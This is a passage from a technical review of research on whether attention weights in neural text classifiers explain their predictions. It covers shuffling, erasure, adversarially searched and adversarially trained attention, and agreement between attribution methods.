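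These replies make it unlikely that noise alone explains the results, but they don't settle whether the most important words get the most attention. Gradients and deletions both measure effects on the output, so they may agree even about the order of minor words. Attention could agree with them only about the top-ranked words. Jain and Wallace concede this, and point out that testing it would require deciding how many words to count as the top.

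### Newer scores disagree with one another too

If low agreement is a sign of a bad explanation, established methods ought to agree among themselves. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, tested five newer ones:

- LIME masks random sets of words and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank text to the real one.
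- DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference input.
- Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP build on Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT respectively. Both approximate SHAP, which divides a prediction among the words by a rule from game theory.

The researchers applied all five to a BiLSTM and to DistilBERT, a compact pretrained transformer, on two sentiment datasets and three datasets of paired texts. These are the mean values of tau, leaving out each SHAP method's comparison with the method it builds on:

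| Comparison | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Newer methods with one another | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Newer methods with attention | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Paired texts also lowered the agreement. On the BiLSTM, the mean tau between the newer methods was 0.54 for single texts and 0.23 for pairs. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), a longer follow-up, reported that even the two SHAP methods, which approximate the same quantity, had a tau of only 0.04 for DistilBERT on SST, compared with 0.81 for the BiLSTM on the same dataset.

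Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using agreement to evaluate attention, since they see no reason to require attention to agree with established methods that do not agree with each other. Their heatmaps also show that tau can be misleading. For one SST sentence, nearly every method highlighted the word "technically" and the maps looked alike, but the average tau was 0.01. They also question whether each prediction has a single ideal ranking. If it does, as their earlier paper argues, at most one of the disagreeing methods can be right. If several rankings are equally valid, faithful methods may disagree, and a low tau is not evidence against any of them.

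The argument is strong for DistilBERT, where attention agreed with the newer methods slightly better than they agreed with one another. It is weaker for BiLSTMs on single texts, the case that Jain and Wallace cared about most. There, the newer methods' 2022 correlations with one another range from 0.44 to 0.97, while attention's correlations with them range from 0.11 to 0.14 on SST and from 0.20 to 0.25 on IMDb. Some of the agreement among the newer methods arises because four of the five use gradients or something close to them. But LIME, which does not, also agreed far better with those four than with attention.

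A method's settings also matter. The 2021 paper used 250 masked versions of each text for LIME, and the 2022 paper used 1,000. For the BiLSTM, LIME's tau with Integrated Gradients rose from 0.25 to 0.65 on IMDb but fell from 0.62 to 0.50 on SST. The classifiers were probably the same, because the correlation between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT is identical in the two papers.

*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) reports that a more appropriate correlation measure and regularised training both raise agreement between methods considerably. Agreement was also higher on texts that were ambiguous to the model during training than on easy ones. This is the opposite of what one would expect if agreement were a sign that the explanations were right.

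*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, argues that much of the disagreement arises because methods with different baselines or different ways of altering the input compute different quantities, "so it would be strange if they agreed". Disagreement is informative only if the methods are meant to measure the same thing. An attention weight does not measure an effect on the output, so a low tau between attention and gradients is weak evidence, but it is a good reason not to read the weight as a measure of that effect.

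### The case for using a method built for the purpose

Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone who trusts gradients enough to judge attention by them would not just use the gradients. They observe that most papers in the dispute share the goal of finding the words most relevant to a prediction, and implicitly address a developer who needs a faithful account of the model. They see no argument for using attention for that goal and user. Feature attribution methods usually cover the whole computation from embeddings to output, whereas attention weights describe one point in it, by which time the encoder may have mixed information from different words. Attention is also hardly more convenient, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass.

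They also distinguish sensitivity from saliency. Sensitivity is the size of the gradient, which shows how strongly the output would react if a word's embedding changed. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding gives saliency, an estimate of how much the current word contributed to the output. A model can be highly sensitive at a position where the current word contributes little, so a developer has to choose between these scores too.

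*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by deriving formulas for the gradient and LIME explanations of an attention-based model. It finds both more insightful than the attention weights alone.

These methods also have limits. Bastings and Filippova note that a single score per word cannot show how words work together, and that some methods give unreliable results. They consider attention's role inside a model a legitimate research subject and allow that attention maps may help other users with other goals.

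Attention weights can also be used as part of an importance score. In *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, keep only the positive gradients and divide the result among the words. They argue that using attention, as a central mechanism of the model, is justified when the aim is to be faithful to the model's architecture.

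The small classifiers in this debate show why it helps to multiply each attention weight by its gradient. Their score is z = Σᵢ αᵢ(θ·hᵢ), so the gradient of z with respect to αᵢ is θ·hᵢ, the evidence at position i, which an attention map leaves out. Multiplying this by αᵢ gives the position's full contribution to the score. In the four-word review, the contributions would be 1.0 for "good", 0.5 for "fun", 0 for "but" and −0.6 for "dull". A method that keeps only positive gradients would drop "dull" again.

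### Agreement with people

Neely and colleagues recommend that practitioners try several explanation methods and have people check whether the results match human intuition, possibly alongside other diagnostic tests. Researchers check the match with human intuition either by asking people to rate the maps or by comparing the maps with words that people have marked.

Vashishth and colleagues asked annotators to rate attention maps for the film reviews described earlier and for bAbI, a set of questions about very short stories. For each task, the researchers mixed 100 examples that had their original weights with 100 that had shuffled weights. The judgements were consistent, with a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between annotators beyond chance, of 0.84 for the reviews and 0.82 for bAbI.

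The annotators approved 98.5% of the original maps for bAbI, a higher share than for the reviews. Shuffling the weights left most review predictions correct but cut the share of correct bAbI answers to 24%. Vashishth and colleagues take this as support for their view that attention reflects a model's reasoning only when the task involves a second text. The evidence for that difference between tasks comes from shuffling the weights, and the human ratings do little to support it because they were high for both tasks.

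In Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, crowd workers saw the three sentences that each of two film-review classifiers weighted most, and chose which set better supported the label. One classifier was trained in the usual way, and the other was also trained on rationales, the sentences that people had marked as reasons for the label. On 166 reviews that both classified correctly, workers preferred the rationale-trained classifier's sentences for 43% and the ordinary classifier's for 20%, and rated them equal for 36%. Workers also preferred the ordinary classifier's sentences to randomly chosen ones, by 57% to 16%.

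Strout and colleagues measured preference in this experiment, not speed, though Bastings and Filippova cite it as evidence that rationale-trained attention helps people finish a task faster. Strout and colleagues also noticed that, in reviews both classifiers got wrong, the rationale-trained model tended to highlight sentences that supported its wrong label, while ordinary attention highlighted more sentences that supported the right one. The sample was small, but if the pattern holds, the weights that people preferred would be worse for spotting mistakes.

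Comparing attention weights with words that annotators have already marked avoids the need for new ratings, but most text datasets have no such marks, according to *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025). Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, used news sentences in which trained annotators had marked the biased wording, on average fewer than two words per biased sentence. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so 0.5 is chance. For four ordinarily trained transformers, last-layer attention scored between 0.47 and 0.55, even though the models classified the sentences well. Multiplying the weights by their gradients raised the scores to between 0.58 and 0.69.

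Training attention on human marks can greatly improve the match, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the measure. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained one part of the attention in BERT, a pretrained transformer, to favour the marked words. On a measure that requires highlighted and marked words to overlap by more than half, the score rose to 0.539, compared with 0.130 for ordinary BERT attention and 0.222 for the best earlier model. On a measure of how well the weights rank marked words above the rest, ordinary BERT did slightly better (0.778 against 0.753). The evidence on faithfulness was mixed. Removing the highlighted words reduced the trained model's confidence by 0.417, slightly less than the 0.447 for ordinary attention. But when only the highlighted words were left,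 its confidence rose by 0.013, while that of ordinary BERT fell by 0.057.

The same training was less successful for Chen and colleagues, bringing last-layer attention closer to the annotators' marks in both of their RoBERTa models but moving it further away in both BERT models. They also masked the marked words and tested how far a small set of each model's attention components could restore its predictions. Success on this test had no consistent relation to how well the model's importance scores matched the annotators' marks, though eight trained versions were too few to detect a modest relation.

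Agreement with people measures plausibility because the comparison does not depend on how the classifier works. The annotators see a text and a label, and their marks would be the same for any model. Nguyen and colleagues built maps from parts of speech and from how often annotators had marked each word, without consulting a classifier. They then trained attention to imitate these maps. On restaurant reviews, the resulting attention matched the human marks better than attention trained directly on the marks. The marks also depend on the annotators' instructions. In one dataset of sentence pairs, the instructions led annotators to leave out words that the two sentences shared, even where those words seem essential to the answer.

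A poor match with human rationales is equally hard to interpret. For instance, classifiers that detect arguments tend to rely on topic-specific vocabulary instead of on how an argument is built, according to *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025). A faithful map of such a classifier would highlight the topic words and score badly against human rationales, but a developer would need that map to find the fault.

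## Changing the weights of a trained model

If the words with the largest attention weights are responsible for a prediction, removing those weights should change the prediction. Researchers can test this by keeping the hidden states from one run of the encoder, substituting other attention weights and recomputing the output. This works because the last steps of the classifier need only the hidden states and a set of attention weights.

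### Shuffling the weights

The simplest way to replace the attention weights is to shuffle them. Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights among the words of a text 100 times, measured how much the output changed each time (the total variation distance, or TVD), and took the median. Vashishth and colleagues also shuffled weights, but counted only how many labels were still correct. The median TVD also reflects changes in the model's confidence.

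Shuffling has little effect on weights that are nearly equal, so Jain and Wallace plotted each text's median change against its largest attention weight. In many texts where one word had much of the weight, the median change was still small. One example is a negative film review in which the word "waste" stood out on the attention map. The model gave this review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the median change after shuffling was 0.006.

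The clearest exception was the positive class in the Diabetes dataset, where shuffling changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace suspect this is because these summaries contain a few indicative words, and the prediction collapses when those words lose their weight. In the invented summary of 1,858 tokens from the uniform-weights check, one such word had a weight of 0.3 and gave a probability of 0.95. Shuffling almost always gives that word a tiny weight, which lowers the probability to about 0.50. A negative summary has no such word, so its weights can be rearranged in almost any way without changing the output much.

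The median TVD can be small even when some shuffles change the output a lot. In the three-word classifier, "good" and "fun" have evidence of +1 and "dull" has −2, so the score depends only on the weight of "dull". A third of all shuffles leave that weight at 0.10 and the probability of "positive" at 0.67. Another third raise the weight to 0.20 and lower the probability to 0.60. The rest raise the weight to 0.70 and lower the probability to 0.25. The median TVD is only 0.07, although one shuffle in three reverses the decision.

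### Searching for different weights that give the same prediction

Jain and Wallace also looked for adversarial attention, meaning weights that differ as much as possible from the original while the prediction stays nearly the same. For each text, they searched for k new sets of weights, α⁽¹⁾ to α⁽ᵏ⁾, that maximise

Σᵢ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α) + 1/(k(k − 1)) · Σᵢ﹤ⱼ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

on the condition that no set moves the output by a TVD of more than ε. The first term rewards distance from the original weights α, and the second rewards variety among the new sets. The tolerance ε was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, where the many possible answers make a larger TVD easier to reach. In practice, the search replaced the strict limit with a heavy penalty for exceeding it. Jain and Wallace then recorded the largest JSD among the sets that stayed within the tolerance.

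In the three-word classifier, the search would move all the weight on "good" to "fun". The new weights of 0, 0.90 and 0.10 still give a score of 0.70, and the JSD is 0.36, though the tolerance allows a slightly larger value. On real texts, the JSD often came close to its maximum of 0.693, and a large weight on one word made this only a little harder. In the negative film review, the search found weights that favoured "was" instead of "waste", while the output stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction. Positive Diabetes summaries were again an exception, with low JSDs.

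JSD can be high even when no important word has lost attention. If a model gives equal weight to all 179 words of a film review, moving all the weight to one of them gives a JSD of 0.68, although the original map did not single out any word. JSD can also rise while the most important word keeps its weight. In the invented Diabetes summary, an adversary has to leave about 0.3 on the indicative word but can gather the remaining 0.7 on any other word, which gives a JSD of about 0.48.

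The fixed tolerance also makes the search easier for confident predictions. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to a score of −4.6, and a tolerance of 0.01 allows any probability from 0 to 0.02, which means any score below −3.9. Weights that make the review look far more negative therefore still count as leaving the prediction unchanged. At a probability of 0.67, the same tolerance allows only scores between about 0.65 and 0.74.

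Wiegreffe and Pinter show a review with the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", which the model rated positive with a score above 0.998. The search put all the weight on one arbitrary word. When a prediction is this confident, many positions may each carry enough positive evidence to keep the score high on their own. Reporting the change in the score z as well as the TVD would help identify such cases.

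Wiegreffe and Pinter also blame the number of weights that the search can adjust to reach a single probability. They note that shuffling disturbed predictions much more in question answering about CNN news stories, the most open-ended of Jain and Wallace's tasks. In the question-answering examples, the adversarial weights also tended to select another occurrence of the right word. In one story, John and Sandra both go to the garden and the question is where Sandra is, so attention can fall on the correct answer in two places.

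### Hospital notes, where attention improves accuracy

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that when a dataset does not need attention, it means little that predictions barely change under different attention weights. Before their paper appeared, Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace had repeated both tests on hospital notes, where attention clearly helped (*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, 2019). The notes for each patient averaged between about 2,600 and 3,900 tokens. With all three encoders they tried, the predictions barely changed under other weights in a large majority of cases.

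They also replaced the learned attention weights with weights from a logistic regression, a simple model that learns one number for each word in the vocabulary. Words with large positive or negative numbers got large weights. The table gives each model's AUROC for telling positive cases from negative ones (0.5 is chance).

| Task | No attention | Learned weights | Weights replaced at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
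| Readmission within 30 days | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Death within a year | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Complications of knee surgery | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Complications of hip surgery | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 25 acute-care conditions | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

For four of the five tasks, the replacement weights kept most or all of the benefit of attention, although they often differed considerably from the learned weights. For the fifth, which covers 25 conditions, they lost more than half of the benefit. The knee-surgery result is uncertain because its test set has only 48 patients with complications.

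These results make it hard to argue that predictions are insensitive to changes in the weights only where attention is unnecessary. However, the comparison models had no attention layer, so the table does not show how well a model with uniform weights would do. The replacement weights also favour predictive words, so their success shows only that several sensible sets of weights can work, not that any weights would work.

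### Erasing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed attention weights instead of moving them. They set the weights of one or more items to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and ran the final layer again. Without rescaling, the weighted average would shrink towards zero in a way that never happened in training. They left the hidden states unchanged because they were testing only whether the weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer, not the harder question of whether the weights also explain the role of the original words.

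The models sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of film, product and business reviews on scales of five or ten classes. Some were hierarchical, and their final attention layer weighted whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. Others had one attention layer over all the words.

For each text, Serrano and Smith compared the item with the largest weight to another item chosen at random. Erasing the top item nearly always changed the output probabilities more than erasing the random one, and in most exceptions the two weights were nearly equal. But the difference in effect was often close to zero, even when the weights differed by 0.4. In the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, erasing the top sentence changed the predicted class for only about 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset.

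One likely reason is redundancy. Serrano and Smith note that a question about sport may contain several sentences that are each enough to identify the topic. No single sentence is then necessary, although together they determine the prediction.

They therefore erased items cumulatively from the top of a ranking until the decision changed. With a good ranking, the decision should change after few erasures. They compared the attention ranking with a random one and with two that use gradients. The gradient ranking orders items by how fast the probability of the predicted class rises with each attention weight, and the product ranking orders them by that gradient multiplied by the weight.

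Attention often did better than the random ranking, but in many cases it was clearly worse than the gradient rankings. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking found a smaller decision-changing set than attention for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, it found the smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as attention did. Nobody can try every possible subset, so the gradient sets may not be the smallest either, but a single smaller set proves that the attention ranking did not find the smallest one for that text.

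Many decisions also changed only after Serrano and Smith had erased a large share of the items. In models that weight every word, this could mean hundreds of words, far too many for a useful explanation. They excluded texts whose decision never changed, even with everything erased.

The gradient ranking worked less well for picking a single item. In 14 of the 24 models, including those without encoders in the total, its top-ranked item changed the decision less often than the item with the largest attention weight. The top-ranked item in the product ranking changed the decision more often than attention's in all 24. Attention weights therefore contain useful information about importance, but they lack some that the gradient provides.

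### Why a large weight can have a small effect

The missing part is the evidence at each position. Write eⱼ for the evidence θ·hⱼ at position j, and μ for the weighted average Σᵢ αᵢeᵢ. In a classifier with a linear final layer, μ is equal to the score z. The weights come from the attention scores sⱼ (also called attention logits) through softmax, so increasing one weight takes weight away from the others. If sⱼ rises by a tiny amount δ, then αⱼ rises by δαⱼ(1 − αⱼ) and every other weight αᵢ falls by δαᵢαⱼ. Multiplying these changes by the evidence and adding them up gives

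∂z/∂sⱼ = αⱼeⱼ − αⱼ Σᵢ αᵢeᵢ = αⱼ(eⱼ − μ)

Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-MIL*, derive the same expression for attention models that classify tissue images. A small change in a position's attention score affects the model's score more when the position has more weight and its evidence is further from the average. If its evidence equals the average, the change has no effect, however large the weight.

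Erasure follows a similar rule. Without position j, the rescaled average is (μ − αⱼeⱼ)/(1 − αⱼ), so erasing the position lowers the score by

αⱼ(eⱼ − μ)/(1 − αⱼ)

This is the gradient divided by the weight that remains. A negative result means that the score rises. The three-word classifier, with μ = 0.70, gives these values:

| Word | Weight | Evidence | Gradient | Change in score after erasure |
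|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.70 | +1 | +0.21 | −0.70 |
| fun | 0.20 | +1 | +0.06 | −0.075 |
| dull | 0.10 | −2 | −0.27 | +0.30 |

The attention weights rank the words as good, fun, dull. The gradient sizes rank them as dull, good, fun, and the sizes of the erasure effects rank them as good, dull, fun. All three rankings are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient describes the effect of a slight shift in attention, while erasure removes a word from the average completely, which magnifies the effect of a word with a large weight.

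The same reasoning explains how a gradient ranking can find a smaller set of tokens whose erasure changes the decision than a ranking by attention weight does. Suppose a full stop has an attention weight of 0.5 and evidence of 0, "good" has a weight of 0.3 and evidence of +2, and "dull" has a weight of 0.2 and evidence of −1. The score is 0.40, so the prediction is positive. If we erase tokens in order of attention weight, the full stop goes first, which raises the score to 0.80, and "good" goes second, which makes the prediction negative. For a positive prediction by a two-class model, the gradient that Serrano and Smith used ranks tokens by their evidence, eⱼ, so "good" goes first, and erasing it alone changes the decision.

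But a ranking by eⱼ ignores the weights, so a word with strong evidence and almost no weight can rank first, even though erasing it has almost no effect. This probably explains why the gradient ranking was worse than attention at choosing a single item in most of the models, while the product ranking was better.

When Chraki and colleagues removed patches from the tissue images in order of attention weight, the model's confidence in its correct predictions did not fall steadily. The formula also explains this result, because removing a patch raises the score if its evidence is below average, just as erasing "dull" does. The cause cannot be information mixing between patches, because the model in this test encodes each patch separately before combining them with attention.

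Chraki and colleagues obtained a steady fall with a model they had trained to produce a second attention map showing evidence against the prediction. But they ranked the patches by the difference between the two maps, so the comparison does not show that ordinary attention weights had become more reliable.

They also ran tests on sets of handwritten digits whose labels follow a fixed rule, so they knew which digits counted for or against each label. In a task with four classes, ordinary attention weights scored 86.8 out of 100 at identifying the supporting digits. The average fell to 53.1 when the measure also covered digits that counted against the label, with low attention treated as a sign of opposing evidence. Passing each digit through the model by itself scored 87.9 on the first measure and 87.7 on the second. As in the three-word example, a low weight does not identify evidence against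 a prediction.

### Are the altered weights fair evidence?

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that attention weights are "not a primitive", meaning that researchers can't treat them as a setting to change independently of the rest of the model. The attention layer computes them from the hidden states, using parameters trained together with the encoder and the final layer. Overriding the weights breaks their connection to the rest of the model, which is what made people expect them to be meaningful. Jain and Wallace accept that a model's own attention layer may be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights.

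The model did not attend to the film review in the way shown by the map that favours "was", which is a good reason not to treat that map as an equally good explanation. This is a weaker reply to the finding that the output hardly depends on where the weight goes. Saying that the review got a negative prediction because the model attended to "waste" implies that the prediction would have been different with less attention there. Overriding the weights is a reasonable test of that claim.

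Searching for alternative attention weights on individual texts is a poor way to estimate how much attention could vary between real models. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to have different attention and found that the search greatly exaggerated how easily the weights could change without affecting the output.

They also argue that a second explanation does not make the first one false, because people use attention as "an explanation; not the explanation". For example, swapping the weights of "good" and "fun" in the three-word classifier changes the attention map (a JSD of 0.147) but not the score. The original map correctly shows that "good" received most of the weight when the model ran, while the swapped map shows weights that the model did not produce. But the model did not have to concentrate on "good" to reach that score, and the original map does not show that the two words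 are interchangeable.

Jain and Wallace anticipated part of this objection. They allow that attention may give a sufficient explanation without giving every possible one, and that this may be acceptable in some situations, but they would prefer a model to highlight all plausible explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that it is reasonable to require a unique explanation if it is, supposed to establish how a model's inputs lead to its outputs, but not if it only needs to be plausible. A later summary of their work, AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), warns against "a one-size-fits-all stance" and encourages researchers to test attention on their own tasks.

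The argument about multiple explanations is weaker against Serrano and Smith's results, because the smaller sets they found come from the same hidden states and original weights, not from a rival attention map. The objection about overriding the weights still applies to some extent, since softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero.

### Can changing attention reveal causes?

In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) reject these experiments on philosophical grounds. They rely on James Woodward's account of causal explanation, which requires a "surgical" intervention. To find the direct effect of A on C when A also influences C through B, a researcher has to change A while holding B constant. If this is impossible, manipulation cannot establish the causal relation.

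They argue that attention fails this requirement because it is only the last part of a long chain of interdependent computations, and conclude that attention weights cannot give causal explanations at all. They therefore agree with Jain and Wallace that attention is not explanation, but deny that the experiments with altered weights can show this causally. They add that an adversarial map might reflect a real causal relation even if people find it strange.

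Grimsley and colleagues recommend other kinds of explanation instead. A mathematical explanation, for example, can show without tracing any causes why nobody could cross each of the bridges of Königsberg exactly once. They worry that attention maps lead people to believe wrongly that they have found the cause of a decision. Someone who wants to change the outcome might then act on the wrong factor.

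Grimsley and colleagues' conclusion seems too strong for the small classifiers in this dispute. The hidden states affect the output both by determining the attention weights and by being what those weights average. Jain and Wallace held the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights, which is the kind of control that Woodward's account requires. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* takes the opposite view to Grimsley and colleagues and argues that researchers need to vary a model's components systematically to isolate causes.

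The objection is more convincing when it concerns words. Changing a weight while holding the hidden states fixed shows how the output depends on that weight. But in a BiLSTM, erasing the weight on "waste" does not remove the word's influence on the hidden states at other positions, so a researcher also has to change the text to learn how the prediction depends on the word itself.

Researchers also cannot change one attention weight alone, because the weights must sum to 1. Erasing "dull" in the three-word classifier raises the score by 0.30. Removing the word's negative contribution accounts for 0.20 of this, and the other 0.10 comes from the extra weight that "good" and "fun" receive. Researchers can still measure the total effect precisely, but attributing all of it to "dull" would be a mistake because the other weights changed too.

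Researchers still use such interventions on newer models. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) removes one token from the attention of a small trained model and rescales the other weights, as Serrano and Smith did. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) replaces one attention map with another in a model that points to objects in images, and finds that this shifts the coordinates the model generates.

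## Training a rival model with different attention

Overriding a classifier's attention weights cannot show that any trained model would produce the new weights by itself. To test this, researchers train a second model and compare its attention with the first model's on the same texts. Two models will differ somewhat even if nobody intends it, so the comparison needs a baseline. Researchers usually get one by retraining the first model with another random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting values of the parameters.

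### How far attention moves between training runs

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained their BiLSTM classifier with eight seeds per dataset and measured the distance (JSD) between the attention weights that different runs gave the same text. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST but varied a lot for negative summaries on Diabetes. Jain and Wallace had found very different weights for those summaries with their text-by-text search, but that finding is less impressive if ordinary retraining has a similar effect.

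The stability of attention weights across seeds on SST may depend on the encoder. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) repeated the seed test in *SEAT* with a plain recurrent network instead of a BiLSTM, and the weights for many SST sentences changed considerably between seeds.

Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained LSTMs and convolutional networks, which combine each word with a few neighbours, on most of Jain and Wallace's datasets. They used ten seeds and compared the fifth of the words with the highest attention weights in each run. On average, 40–60% of the most important words differed between seeds, and Diabetes was an especially unstable dataset. Their measure was the Jaccard distance, the share of words on either list that are not on both:

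1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Jaccard distance makes the differences look larger than a reader might expect. Two lists of ten words that share seven have a distance of 6/13, or 0.46. If the 40–60% is a Jaccard distance, two runs share between 57% and 75% of their top words. Two random selections of a fifth of the words in a long text would share only about 20% of their words, for a distance of about 0.89.

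Madhyastha and Jain found similar instability in gradient scores and in LIME, so the instability is not specific to attention. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) found the same for pretrained transformers. It compared pairs of classifiers that differed only in the initial values of the layers added on top of the pretrained encoder. Even on texts where both made the same prediction, the top quarter of words by gradient score had an average Jaccard overlap of only 68%. The overlap was 69% when one of the two classifiers had untrained top layers, which suggests that much of the agreement came from the shared encoder. For SHAP, the overlap was 65% between trained classifiers and 29% when one had untrained top layers.

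Attention in language models also varies between training runs. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 configurations of small GPT-style models, most of them 50 times each. Each layer of these models has several attention modules, called heads. The researchers matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of another run, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical patterns. In one eight-layer model, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Choosing the best match inflates these scores somewhat. Replacing the optimiser Adam with AdamW, which shrinks parameters differently, made attention more stable in the deeper models and barely changed the quality of their predictions.

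*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) looked for attention heads that attend to the previous token. Across random seeds, these heads tended to appear at a similar point in training, after about 1,000 steps, but their positions in the network varied considerably.

Attention maps can vary between seeds and still be faithful, because two training runs may produce models that process the same text differently. The variation does limit what someone can learn about the world from one model. If a hospital retrains its diabetes classifier and the attention moves to other words, the first map was poor evidence about which words in a summary indicate diabetes, even if it described the first classifier correctly.

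### The trained adversary

Retraining with another seed shows how much attention happens to vary. To find out how much it can vary, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models to have different attention. They started with an ordinary classifier, the base model b, and trained a new model a of the same design to minimise this loss on each text:

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

Here ŷ is a model's output and α is its attention weights. The first term penalises the new model for departing from the base model's predictions, and the second rewards it for attending to different words. The loss does not use the correct labels.

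Unlike in Jain and Wallace's search, the new weights have to come from an attention layer that uses the same parameters for every text in the dataset. But the adversary can also learn a new encoder and final layer.

λ sets how much weight the loss gives to changing the attention relative to matching the base model's predictions. With λ = 0, the new model is trained only to match the predictions. The useful values are very small because KL can be large. Suppose the base model gives a word a weight of 0.00001 and the new model moves all its attention there. KL is then ln(1/0.00001), or about 11.5. With λ = 0.0008, the KL term lowers the loss by about 0.009, so the move reduces the total loss only if it raises the TVD by less than that.

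Wiegreffe and Pinter tried 10 to 16 values of λ per dataset. The table shows the adversaries with the highest F1 scores among those with an average JSD above 0.4. The last column gives the TVD of a model trained only to imitate the original model.

| Dataset | λ | F1, base model | F1, adversary | JSD | TVD | TVD with λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
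| Anemia | 0.0005 | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.481 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| SST | 0.000525 | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.514 | 0.036 | 0.032 |
| IMDb | 0.0008 | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.011 |

A JSD of 0.4 is a substantial change. In the three-word classifier, moving all the weight of "good" to "fun" gave a JSD of 0.36. Yet each adversary classifies the test texts about as well as its base model. Most of the remaining TVD comes from imperfect imitation, since even a pure imitator differs somewhat from the base model. On IMDb, SST and Diabetes, the different attention added only 0.003 or 0.004 to the TVD.

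### Reading the curve

Each value of λ gives one adversary, which Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted as a point with JSD on the horizontal axis and TVD on the vertical axis. A convex curve through these points, flat at first and rising late, would mean that attention can change a lot before the predictions do, which would support Jain and Wallace. A concave curve, rising steeply at the start, would mean that even a modest change in attention shifts the predictions substantially.

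Most of the curves were convex. On IMDb, the TVD was 0.014 at a JSD of 0.405, 0.022 at 0.615 and 0.038 at 0.691, which is close to the maximum JSD. F1 at that last point was still 0.888. SST was the most extreme case, as attention could change almost without limit while the predictions stayed practically the same. Performance suffered more on Diabetes, where the adversary's F1 had dropped to 0.690 at a JSD of 0.646, below the 0.706 of the model with uniform weights. For positive Diabetes summaries alone, which have few indicative words, the curve was nearly concave.

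The plots also include the results of Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search, which lie well below the curves. For the same JSD, predictions change more with a trained model than they did in the search, which is why Wiegreffe and Pinter consider the search's results exaggerated.

The shape of a curve is weaker evidence than it looks. Wiegreffe and Pinter list only one result per λ, and the results are erratic. On SST, raising λ from 0.00052 to 0.000525 increased the JSD from 0.150 to 0.514, but at 0.000535 it was 0.420. Plotting TVD against JSD also favours a convex shape, because JSD cannot exceed 0.693, whereas the KL term in the loss can keep growing and pushing the TVD up. A curve therefore tends to turn upwards at its right-hand end. The loss is also badly suited to finding concave curves, because if TVD rises concavely with KL, the lowest loss is at one end of the curve for every λ.

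Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, trained adversaries with the same λ values as the first team but got different results on individual datasets. On SST, the JSD was 0.316 instead of 0.514, with the same TVD of 0.036. On IMDb, the JSD was 0.482 instead of 0.405, and the TVD was 0.021 instead of 0.014. The general finding still held, since accuracy stayed close to normal on all seven classification datasets. On AG News, where uniform weights do almost as well as learned ones, the adversary reached a JSD of 0.664 with a TVD of only 0.009.

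Wen and colleagues also tried question answering and natural language inference, but the method did not produce different attention on those tasks. This may be because they followed Jain and Wallace's model for sentence pairs, in which the second sentence reaches the classifier only through the attention weights, so a rival model has less freedom to change them. The method may also have needed other values of λ.

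### Why both sides can cite the result

The adversary strengthens Jain and Wallace's case because it is a complete, trained classifier that makes nearly the same predictions as the original while attending to different words. This removes the objection that no trained model had produced the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this and write that it should give pause to anyone who hopes to find one true, faithful explanation of a prediction in the attention weights.

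Defenders of attention as an explanation can point to the drawbacks of the extreme rivals and to the differences between datasets. The trained adversaries' weights were also less strange than those found by the search. In the review that praised "brilliant and moving performances", for example, the trained adversary gave several words weights above 0.1 instead of putting all the weight on one. Adversarial weights were also usually much worse than ordinary ones at helping a simpler network classify the texts.

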